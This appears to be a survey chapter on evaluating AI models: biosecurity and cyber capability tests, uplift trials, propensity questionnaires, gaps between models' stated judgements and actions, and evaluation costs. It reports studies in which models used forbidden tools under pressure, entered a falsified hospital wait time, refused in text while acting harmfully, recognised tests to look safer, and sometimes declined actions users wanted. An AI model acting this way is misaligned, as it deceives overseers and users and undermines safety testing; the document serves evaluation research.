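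The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers problems that arise in experiments with viruses. Its writers tried to ask about practical know-how that isn't on the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that 172 of its 279 questions include images.

The test has answer options but is hard to pass by guessing. The model sees a list of statements and must select all the true ones and only those. With five statements there are 32 possible selections, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time. Ho and Berg note that this format was harder for models than writing a free answer to the same questions. Removing the options would therefore have made this test easier, although it lowered scores on GPQA Diamond.

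Expert virologists scored 22.1% on average, even with internet access and questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score in June 2025, at 43.8%. Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1.

These scores don't show that the model is a better virologist than the experts. People who miss nearly four in five of the questions still run virology laboratories, so the work must depend largely on things the test doesn't measure. Some questions are also so specialised that experts may not agree on the answers. Small differences between models' scores mean little. When Anthropic updated the software it uses to run the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order.

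Ho and Berg still consider VCT much more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP, because it is so difficult and covers know-how that someone working with animal viruses would need. They think a model that outscores experts on VCT may well be able to help an amateur, but they remain sceptical of drawing that conclusion from questions with answer options.

### Planning the whole process

Li and colleagues cautioned that a model that can answer many separate questions, like those on their test, may be unable to put the answers together. Anthropic therefore also uses two long virology tasks, in which a model must design a complex process from beginning to end. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other.

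The result is still only a plan, and someone has to judge whether it would work. An automatic grader can score plans too highly, as the UK AI Security Institute's grader did with the petunia plans.

Anthropic has a similar problem with another of its tests, which checks whether a model can design DNA that gets past the safety screening of companies that make DNA to order. The grading may reject designs that would work and accept ones that wouldn't. Anthropic doubts that the results are very informative about real designs and intends to stop using the test. In terms of Bayes' rule, i can be high even for a task that looks very demanding, because incapable models can pass if the grading is flawed.

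### Novices in a real laboratory

An uplift study can show whether a model's knowledge helps people do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift study so far in a biology laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 had internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 people had only the internet.

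Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. The trial's three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy.

Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The differences on individual tasks were not statistically significant either. The largest was in growing cells, where 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without them.

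The trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but far fewer did. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

Suppose someone thought beforehand that the models were equally likely to double the odds or to make no difference. If the models doubled the odds, the trial would have a 64% chance of a null result. If they made no difference, that chance would be about 95%. The null result therefore lowers the probability that the models doubled the odds from 50% to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.95), or about 40%. The 50% is invented, but the small drop shows that this result is only weak evidence against a doubling.

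Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI assistance makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. They also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people reached the step in the group with AI models than in the group without. The AI models therefore probably helped a little, and are unlikely to have multiplied the chance of success by more than about 2.6.

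### Where the laboratory and the question sets disagree

Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their high scores on VCT, ProtocolQA and LAB-Bench's questions about assembling DNA. In the laboratory, the models were least useful for assembling DNA, and often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. People who used them submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people who didn't, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

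One explanation is that the models could recognise a correct design among options but not produce one. Another is that the novices didn't know how to ask or how to spot a mistake. LABBench2 could help separate these explanations, because it requires models to produce a complete design without a novice's involvement and checks that design by computer simulation. If a model does well there but its users still fail, the problem lies in how the model and its users work together, as it did in the Oxford trial of medical advice.

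Growing cells proved easier than Hong and colleagues had expected. It requires sterile technique and the ability to spot unhealthy cells, which people usually learn in person, yet more than half of the participants without AI succeeded. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

This matters for a common argument against worrying about AI and biological weapons, that laboratory work depends on manual skills no text can teach. Before the trial's results came out, Ho and Berg suspected that this argument was somewhat overstated. The trial gives their view some support, at least for one basic technique, although very few participants completed all the core tasks.

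The high scores on question sets are compatible with the small effect in the laboratory, because the models had the relevant knowledge but the novices needed more than knowledge. An evaluator who had treated the VCT score as proof of danger would have overestimated how much these models helped.

### What Epoch AI made of the companies' tests

Ho and Berg examined what eight AI companies had published about their biological tests by June 2025. Four of them, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had published no results. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Most of the well-known question sets were close to saturation.

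Companies gave so few details about their other tests that outsiders could hardly judge them. In one Anthropic trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon with and without a model. Anthropic would have taken a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk. But the people without a model scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would mean a score of 125%, and Anthropic hadn't explained how the scale worked. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy keeps useful information from attackers, but don't think this explains omissions like this one.

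They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but they also thought that Anthropic was "largely justified" in adding stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 that spring. Both conclusions make sense if a developer wants safeguards even when the danger is fairly unlikely, for example whenever it estimates the probability at above 5%. In the invented example, the starting estimate of 20% and the estimate of 26% after a pass on the easy test are both above that threshold, so the developer could leave the safeguards out only if the model failed.

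Easy tests are useful under such a policy only while some new models still fail them, because a failure is the only result that would change the decision.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI set their safeguards

Anthropic justified the protections for Opus 4 by saying that "clearly ruling out" the risk was no longer possible. OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" biological and chemical capability, although the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

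Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new one.

Anthropic used VCT, the long virology tasks and the DNA screening test to assess whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the CB-1 threshold. It says the model may have crossed it, and applies the safeguards as though it had. More precise tests would not change much, because the safeguards are already in place.

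CB-2 is harder to judge because models already do well on the automatic tests for it. In one test, the model gets measurements of some RNA sequences, predicts the results for others and designs new sequences. Mythos 5.1 did better than three quarters of the 57 skilled people who took the same test. Anthropic calls such a result necessary but insufficient for the ability to design new biological sequences.

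The decision therefore rested largely on the judgment of people who had worked with the model. Experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with it and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 is comparable to a world-leading specialist. No expert gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

Reviewers also described weaknesses that would be hard to see in a test score. The model presented overly optimistic plans, made errors of scale and rarely had a new idea. Experts who challenged it could catch these mistakes, but less knowledgeable users tended to build on them. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2.

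This approach rules out a danger by pointing to something the model can't do, so it is only as reliable as the attempts to get the model to do it. Anthropic itself says that even experienced researchers find it difficult to get the most scientific help out of a model. An attacker with more time or better tools might avoid some of the weaknesses.

Anthropic had already called its CB-2 decision on the earlier Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, the version of the company's safety policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis than earlier versions did on ruling specific capabilities in or out, and more on assessing overall risk.

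In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees but asks what result would have changed the decision. In one exercise, teams of specialists used the model to write research plans in 16 hours. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Evaluators will therefore see either little danger or rapid growth, depending on whether they look at feasibility or time saved. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

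### Newer models, expert users and slow trials

Participants in the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. Models have since improved, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst current models could do. They note that newer AI tools for biology make far fewer of the DNA sequence errors that were a major obstacle in the trial. The trial is therefore poor evidence that a model from late 2026 is safe. Its comparison between test scores and practical help is of more lasting use, because a later trial can repeat it to see whether the gap has narrowed.

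People other than novices might also misuse a model. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The same model might help a trained biologist more than a beginner, because the biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. But the biologist also has less to learn, and a trial with novices can't show which effect is larger.

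In an exercise for Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctorates, each working with someone skilled at using AI models, had 16 hours to develop a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The two teams with a specialist in plant diseases scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and one team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The model may have made up for much of the missing expertise. But there were only five teams and none worked without AI, so the generalists might have done well without the model.

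Trials are also slow. The sessions in Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025, and the results came out the following February. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and its successor about ten weeks later, which left too little time to run a trial like this for each model. The company skips uplift trials for some models that are no more capable than earlier ones. Ho and Berg suggest running the most thorough studies at regular intervals, such as every six months, rather than for every model.

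Between trials, the quick, cheap tests can show whether the last trial's results still apply. If a new model scores about the same on VCT and the long tasks as the models in the trial, it probably helps people about as much as they did. If it scores far higher, the results are out of date. This works only if scores on the cheap tests rise along with practical usefulness. Coefficient Giving lists whether they do as an open question, and has offered to fund research on when a cheap test should lead to an expensive one.

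### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity tests have also moved from questions to practical work, but here evaluators can let a model carry out the dangerous act on a copy of real software without harming anyone. A model that breaks into a faithful copy of a protected system has shown that it can do so, whereas even an excellent plan for a biological experiment may fail in the laboratory. WMDP's questions cover the stages of a cyberattack, so a high score shows only knowledge. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, the hardest of which take people days. Coefficient Giving pointed out that even these don't directly test whether a model can find serious, previously unknown flaws in well-protected systems. That ability is now part of OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit such flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it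 can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI first announced, based on test results and expert assessments, that it could not rule out this level of ability in its next frontier model. It later released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as its first model to reach the level (OpenAI, 2026).

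## Can multiple-choice questions show how a model will behave?

Tests of dangerous ability measure what a model can do, but evaluators also need to know what it tends to do. A model that could break into a server may never try, while a less capable one may try whenever it gets stuck. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models the chance to use forbidden tools and found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between how capable a model was and how often it used them.

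A model needs some knowledge or a shortcut to choose the right option on a chemistry question. But if the question is about whether it would deceive a user, it only needs to identify the answer the tester wants, which it can choose whether or not it would behave that way.

### Questions about a model's inclinations

In 2022 Anthropic published thousands of multiple-choice questions about risks from advanced AI, such as a desire for power or a willingness to work with other AIs. People wrote roughly a third of them, and language models wrote the rest. Anthropic reported that models could write such tests in minutes, while people needed days or months.

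Here is an invented question of this kind. You look after a small charity's computers, and the director offers you permanent access to every staff account. Do you accept?

(A) Yes, I could fix problems faster  (B) No, I only need access to the accounts I'm repairing

The answer key marks A as power-seeking, but a model trained to be helpful might choose A because the director offered the access and accepting it sounds more useful. The model might also favour the first option or tend to say yes. A tester could check for these habits by swapping the options and rewording the question. Even if the model still chose A, the tester would know how it answers such questions but not whether it would take access that nobody had offered. Choosing B is also weak evidence of how the model would behave, because it gives up nothing by declining imaginary access.

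BBQ, the test of social stereotypes, is less direct because it doesn't ask a model to describe itself. A question in its style might describe a pensioner and a student asking for help with a library computer, then ask which of them was bad with technology. If a model keeps choosing the pensioner when nothing in the text supports that choice, its answers show the stereotype. Scores run from −1 (strongly against the stereotypes) to 1 (strongly in line with them).

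Eight people spent six months building BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, but a bias score of 0 doesn't show that a model is unbiased. Anthropic's models once scored 0 because they didn't answer the questions, and a model whose biased answers cancelled out would also score 0. A model could even answer every question fairly and still write less enthusiastic job references for people from some groups.

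### An audit of 24,500 questions

In 2024, researchers audited Anthropic's risk questions, about 24,500 of them in 16 categories. They gave two models both the human-written and the model-written questions in each category. A model should have scored about the same on both sets if they measured the same tendency, but the scores differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku's power-seeking score was 25% on the human-written questions and 88% on the model-written ones.

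Some of the model-written questions were broken. One had "PICK THIS" after one option and "DON'T PICK THIS" after the other. Some entries had options but no question, and some questions appeared more than ten times. The answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were reversed, which could explain much of Haiku's result. If the 88% came from the reversed key, the correct figure would be 12%, and the gap would shrink from 63 points to 13.

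Other questions couldn't measure the trait even with a correct answer key. In the categories about whether a model knows what it is, the wrong option was often something only a person would say, such as a remark about loving spicy food. The auditors detected such questions by telling a model to answer as extremely as it could in each direction. If its answers hardly changed, the question couldn't distinguish models with the trait from models without it.

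The human-written questions weren't a reliable standard either. A language model rated their quality at 7.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.1 for the model-written ones. When the auditors had a newer model write questions on the topics people had chosen, the difference between the two sets fell to 2 or 3 points. The older questions' topics and flaws therefore probably caused the original gap, and a developer who used only one set could easily have misjudged a model.

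### Political opinions with and without options

Even with better questions, a model might give different answers if it could reply freely. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues tested this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), using the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements on subjects such as taxes and religion. Each statement has four possible responses, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

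When Röttger and colleagues showed ten models the options without requiring them to choose, the most compliant model chose one for only 76% of the statements. Most of the earlier studies they reviewed had avoided this problem by ordering models to choose. Röttger and colleagues tried several such orders, including one in which they told the models that the user would otherwise lose their job.

They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write freely, for example in a blog post, but to take a clear position. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing when it had options to mostly disagreeing when it wrote freely on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did the same on 23. No statement changed in the other direction. The options may have made the models more inclined to agree, or free writing may have made them more inclined to disagree.

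GPT-3.5 was only somewhat more consistent when it wrote freely. Small changes in the wording of the request led it to contradict itself on 13 statements, compared with 23 when it had to choose from options.

These models are old, but the answer options offered still affect such comparisons. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that models endorsed in the abstract with their choices in specific situations. The two matched better when models could answer the abstract questions neutrally. When models could also stay neutral in the specific situations, many did so consistently, and the match largely disappeared.

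### Comparing answers with actions

A freely written opinion is still only text. Several recent studies instead compare a model's answers with what it does when it can act.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether models check with the user before acting. A model first saw a request, such as cleaning up a downloads folder, and a proposed action. It chose whether to go ahead, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Later, it got the same request as a task, with simulated tools to carry it out.

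*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) gave models harmful requests in an ordinary chat and then again with tools. In PropensityBench, Sehwag and colleagues asked models whether they were allowed to use a dangerous tool, and separately put them under pressure to use it. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) asked models what a person in a difficult situation should do, then put the models in that person's place.

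| Study | Cases | Models | Answers | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pochampally | 48 scenarios | Ten | One model chose to ask the user 47.5% of the time | The same model asked 4.2% of the time, and all ten asked less often |
| *Behavior Beyond Text* | 384 harmful requests | Five | Models refused 44% to 76% in chat | Of the requests they had refused, 11% to 54% led to unsafe tool use |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 5,874 tasks | Open and commercial models, up to 2025 | Models said the tool was forbidden over 99% of the time | They used it in 10.5% (o3) to 79% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of tasks |
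| Reblitz-Richardson | 248 scenarios | Five open models | Models said which option was right | OLMo-3 chose an option it had judged wrong in about a fifth of the scenarios that passed screening, while three models showed no detectable gap |

The size of these gaps doesn't depend only on whether the model was acting. In DelegationBench, a model giving its opinion was shown a proposed action, but a model using tools had to think of one itself. The model using tools may sometimes have not asked because it had thought of a safer action. Three of the models followed explicit written rules almost perfectly when Pochampally provided them, and the gap appeared when the user's wishes were unclear.

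Reblitz-Richardson used answer options for both the judgement and the action, so the format can't explain why the two differed. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office and has to report the average emergency-room wait, which is 38 minutes. A figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. OLMo-3 consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure. When put in Dana's position, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

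However, OLMo-3 could reason before it judged Dana's choice but had to reply with a single letter when it acted. When the model reasoned about the stakes before acting, it less often chose the option it had judged wrong. An agent that thinks before it acts may therefore behave better than these figures suggest.

Random variation can also look like inconsistency. Reblitz-Richardson cites an earlier experiment by Strakhov and Claude in which nine models reversed 47.6% of 351 choices when they acted on a dilemma instead of discussing it. The experiment recorded only one answer per setting. If a model picks one of two options 70% of the time in both settings, single answers from the two settings will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Reblitz-Richardson reduced this problem by running each action 32 times.

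A model can refuse a request and still act on it in the same reply. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which models made substantive tool calls, and found that 8.6% combined a harmful action with a refusal or an ethical objection. Someone who read only the text could have mistaken these for safe replies. Llama 4 Scout did this in half of its 272 cases, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no such calls.

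### Can a model predict its own behaviour?

If models described themselves accurately, evaluators could ask about situations that are too expensive or dangerous to stage. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models how often they would do certain things, such as give in to a user who wrongly disputes a correct answer. They then checked how closely each model's predictions matched where it misbehaved more and where it misbehaved less on nine tests.

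| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's estimate from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's choice of which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour | 0.22 |
| The model's estimate after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's estimate for AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| The average behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

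Asking models to choose between two situations worked better than asking them for a direct estimate, perhaps because they didn't have to state an unflattering figure about themselves. But models predicted their own behaviour no better than that of AI agents in general, so their answers seem to draw on general knowledge about AI. On PropensityBench, they also underestimated their own misbehaviour by an average of 42 percentage points.

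Many earlier studies of self-description used personality questionnaires written for people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) examines whether the poor results come from the models or from the questionnaires, which have limited power to predict behaviour. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits specific to language models, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers. The models answered consistently, but their answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of the models' writing. The highest correlation was 0.40, for wordiness.

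Short questions predict some behaviour much better. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models which of 72 possible donation recipients they preferred. These preferences almost perfectly predicted which recipients the models recommended to a user, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This isn't surprising, because recommending one of two recipients is very similar to choosing a favourite.

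The preferences hardly affected the models' work. On a reading test where correct answers would supposedly earn money for a recipient, even the clearest effect was less than one percentage point. The researchers found no effect on agentic tasks, but they tested only ten recipients there and could have missed a small effect.

### Why evaluators prefer longer scenarios

A longer version of the charity question could have the director ask the model to restore a lost grant application before a 5 p.m. deadline. The only backup is in the account of a colleague who isn't answering messages. While searching for it, the model finds a file that contains the colleague's password.

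The model now has to weigh finishing the job against respecting the colleague's privacy. It has no list of options, so it must decide for itself whether to use the password, keep trying to reach the colleague or tell the director about the problem. In a multiple-choice question, the proper course would be listed among the answers, which would bring it to the model's attention.

The model's choice also changes what happens next, so a single question can't test both the decision and how the model explains it. If the model leaves the account alone, the charity may miss the deadline. If it logs in, the evaluator can have the director ask how it found the file and see whether it admits using the password.

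### Contrived situations and disputed readings

Long scenarios can also give misleading results. In PropensityBench, the safe tool always fails, so a model can finish the task only by using the forbidden one. The model first works without pressure, then receives up to 12 messages of rising pressure, and using the forbidden tool at any stage counts as a failure. A model with a 5% chance of using it at each of these 13 stages would fail 49% of the tasks. OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool only about 2% of the time before the pressure began. The final scores are therefore a poor estimate of how often models would misbehave in ordinary work.

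Small changes to a scenario, such as renaming a tool, can also change the score a great deal. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the dangerous tools harmless-sounding names, o4-mini's failure rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the warnings about the tools' effects stayed the same. They conclude that the model relied more on alarming words than on what the tools did.

Scenarios take longer to build and run than multiple-choice questions, so evaluators have fewer of them. If a model misuses a password once in every 1,000 scenarios, evaluators who run 50 have a 95% chance of missing it. Behaviour in one set of scenarios also may not carry over to another. When Blandfort and Pawar tested models on new scenarios written from descriptions of the original tests, the results correlated at 0.14 with the original behaviour. For a set of scenarios about blackmail and leaking secrets, the correlation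 was 0.56.

People may also disagree about what a model should have done. Three computer-science students labelled the DelegationBench scenarios, and all three agreed on only 79 of 156. In 12 of the scenarios, the proposed action went beyond what the user had asked for. Models almost always declined to take it, but in eight of the 12, most of the students would have taken it.

A mismatch between a model's words and actions doesn't always reveal a bad tendency, because the model may lack the skill to act on what it knows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can predict an opponent's next move in a game and still fail to adapt their own play.

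### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of real situations, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. The evaluator will then see it misbehave in only 2% of tests. Recognising a test could also make the model behave worse, if it treats the scenario as fiction and plays the villain.

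Questionnaires are easy to recognise, and *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) identifies the transparency of their questions as a weakness. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes earlier work in which several families of models gave more socially desirable answers once they could tell they were being evaluated.

Models can also recognise scenarios as tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could identify tests of its alignment and, often, their exact purpose. Some of the strongest models in Blandfort and Pawar's study hardly ever misbehaved on the agentic tests, and the researchers can't rule out that these models recognised they were being tested.

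It is hard to say which kind of test models recognise more often. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), some developers' reports measure recognition by signs inside the model, and others by what it writes or does. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the share of replies that mention a test isn't the same as the share of tests the model recognised.

### Where short questions still help

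Short questions can test behaviour if the model has to act on its choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. One experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 40 or 80 numbers into Roman numerals. Models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, which a user asking one question at a time would probably never notice. The experiments cost about $800 in total.

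Short questions are also useful for tracking one narrow trait across many versions of a model. The options and wording stay the same, so a change in the answers probably reflects a change in the model. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test on similar grounds. It acknowledges that four options can't capture a full political view, but argues that they provide a consistent basis for comparing many models.

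Suppose a developer asks every new version of its model the same 500 questions about taking unauthorised access, and the share of worrying answers rises from 5% to 20%. Chance alone would rarely change the share by more than about 3 points, so the developer has good reason to run longer scenarios before release. A fall from 20% to 5% would be less informative, because the new version might just be better at working out which answer the developer wants.

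## When are reasoning-intensive evaluations worth their cost?

Wang and colleagues spent about $800 to find out which tasks 20 models prefer. Tests of longer tasks can cost far more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of about $40,000 for running nine models on nine agentic benchmarks. That paid only for computing, because other researchers had already written the tasks. An evaluator who builds a new test also has to pay people to write and check the tasks, attempt them for comparison and sometimes grade the results.

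### Paying people to write and attempt tasks

The $500,000 in prizes for Humanity's Last Exam averages $200 for each of the 2,500 questions in the final set. But there were only 550 prizes, so at least 1,950 of those questions earned no prize. An evaluator without a famous project and a $5,000 top prize may not find as many experts willing to write questions when they might win nothing.

Checking questions is expensive too. Skilled non-experts spent over half an hour on each GPQA question, so one such attempt at all 448 takes at least 224 hours and costs at least $11,200 at $50 an hour. That excludes pay for the experts who wrote and reviewed the questions. If a FrontierMath problem takes a specialist eight hours, having one specialist independently solve each of 100 problems costs $40,000 at the same rate, and $50 an hour is low for a research mathematician.

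Realistic tasks can be much cheaper to collect if they come from people's ordinary work. *AssistantBench* (2024), a test of agents that search the web, recruited 35 people online to suggest such tasks. It paid them $20 an hour and allowed 15 minutes for each task, or $5 per task.

Human baselines often cost more than writing the tasks. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, paid qualified biologists $200 for each task they finished within five hours. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well models choose and interpret experiments, gave 24 experienced researchers 4 to 16 paid hours each to read about the field before they saw the task, a total of between 96 and 384 hours.

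METR's original time-horizon estimates used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). At $50 an hour, the attempts would cost about $126,000.

METR calculates a task's length only from successful attempts, and 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Lee estimates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. If half of such attempts fail, METR would pay about $16,000 for each usable time. It would also have to find programmers who can leave their jobs for a month.

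For the 2023 call that led to $25 million in grants, Open Philanthropy expected to give each project between $300,000 and $3 million over six months to two years. Its 2025 call, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, widened the range to between $200,000 and $5 million. A set of human attempts as large as METR's would use more than 40% of a $300,000 grant.

### Running the agents

The cost of running an agent depends on the benchmark, the model and the scaffold. The table shows some of the costs published by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and collected in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026).

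| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost of one run | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (small version) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 |

Testing one agent on seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks cost about $800 at the median prices. On SWE-bench, the cost per task ranged from 8 cents to $32. A developer who tests every change to an agent pays these costs repeatedly. *EarlyEval* (2026) gives a cost of more than $2,200 for one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software tasks that involve images, with the most expensive of the three models it lists.

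Published costs can also be wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) recalculated the leaderboard's costs from its records of how much text each model read and wrote. One run listed at $489 had cost about $42, because the leaderboard had miscounted text that the provider stores and charges for at a discount. Some of the highest costs in the table may therefore be too high.

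Paying for more computing doesn't always improve results. When Kapoor and colleagues set models to reason for longer, accuracy fell in most runs. They also had to discard results they had paid for from one customer-service agent, because the agent's setup had leaked test data. They discovered the leak only by having a language model read the logs.

For long tasks, a model's attempt usually costs much less than a person's. An essay on the forum LessWrong estimates that leading models complete tasks at the limit of their time horizon for about 3% of what a person would charge. But an evaluator pays for the human baseline only once, and pays for new runs whenever a new model comes out. METR runs each task six times per model. If each run costs 3% of a human attempt, testing one model costs 18% of that attempt, and testing six models costs more than the attempt itself.

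Some tasks need a much larger budget to show what a model can do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that people had already optimised heavily, with up to $10,000 to spend on computing. METR estimated that people had needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each further 1% of speed. A budget of a few dollars would not have been enough to test whether a model could do that work.

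### Grading and waiting

Expert grading is cheap if each judgement is quick. For *A-Bench* (2024), which tests whether models can judge AI-generated images, 15 people with photography experience did the labelling for about $2,400, or about 200 hours of work at $12 an hour. By contrast, experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt at reproducing a research paper in *PaperBench*. If each attempt took 20 hours to grade at $50 an hour, grading one agent's work on all 20 papers would cost $20,000.

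Long tests also delay results. METR says a time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. In May 2026, METR still had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

Engineers can remove some of this delay. Kapoor and colleagues report that a single benchmark could take a person-week to set up and weeks to run when its tasks ran one at a time. They wrote common software for nine benchmarks and spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines. This cut both steps to hours, though it doesn't speed up the people who check the runs.

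### Fewer tasks, wider margins

Because long tasks are expensive, evaluators use fewer of them, and the scores become less precise. If a test has n questions and a model answers a share p of them correctly, the standard error of the score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the standard error, and it is widest when a model scores 50%. At that score, the margin is ±0.9 points on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, and ±7 points on GPQA Diamond, which has 198. With 30 agentic tasks it is ±18 points, so a model that scores 50% could plausibly succeed on 32% to 68% of tasks of that kind.

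Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. At the median price of $3.26 per SWE-bench task, running 30 tasks costs about $98. Matching MMLU-Pro's margin would take 12,032 tasks, which someone would have to write, and running a single agent on them would cost about $39,000, nearly as much as the whole leaderboard cost.

Evaluators could instead run the same 30 tasks several times, but this would remove only the luck in each attempt, not the luck in which tasks ended up in the test. Of METR's tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, the model always passed about a third and always failed another third, so METR would learn nothing new by running those again.

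The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of success on each of the remaining tasks. The spread in success rates between tasks then contributes 0.167 to the variance, and the luck within tasks contributes 0.083. With r runs of each task,

SE = √(0.167/n + 0.083/(n × r))

| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | ±17.9 points |
| 30 | 8 | 240 | ±15.1 points |
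| 30 | unlimited | unlimited | ±14.6 points |
| 240 | 1 | 240 | ±6.3 points |

For the same number of runs, adding new tasks reduces the margin of error far more than repeating the existing ones. Repeats are still useful if the evaluator cares about these particular 30 tasks or wants to know how reliably the model does each one.

The longest tasks have the largest effect on METR's estimates because there are few of them. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours when Lee wrote about it, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could move an estimate of about 14.5 hours to roughly 8 or 20 hours.

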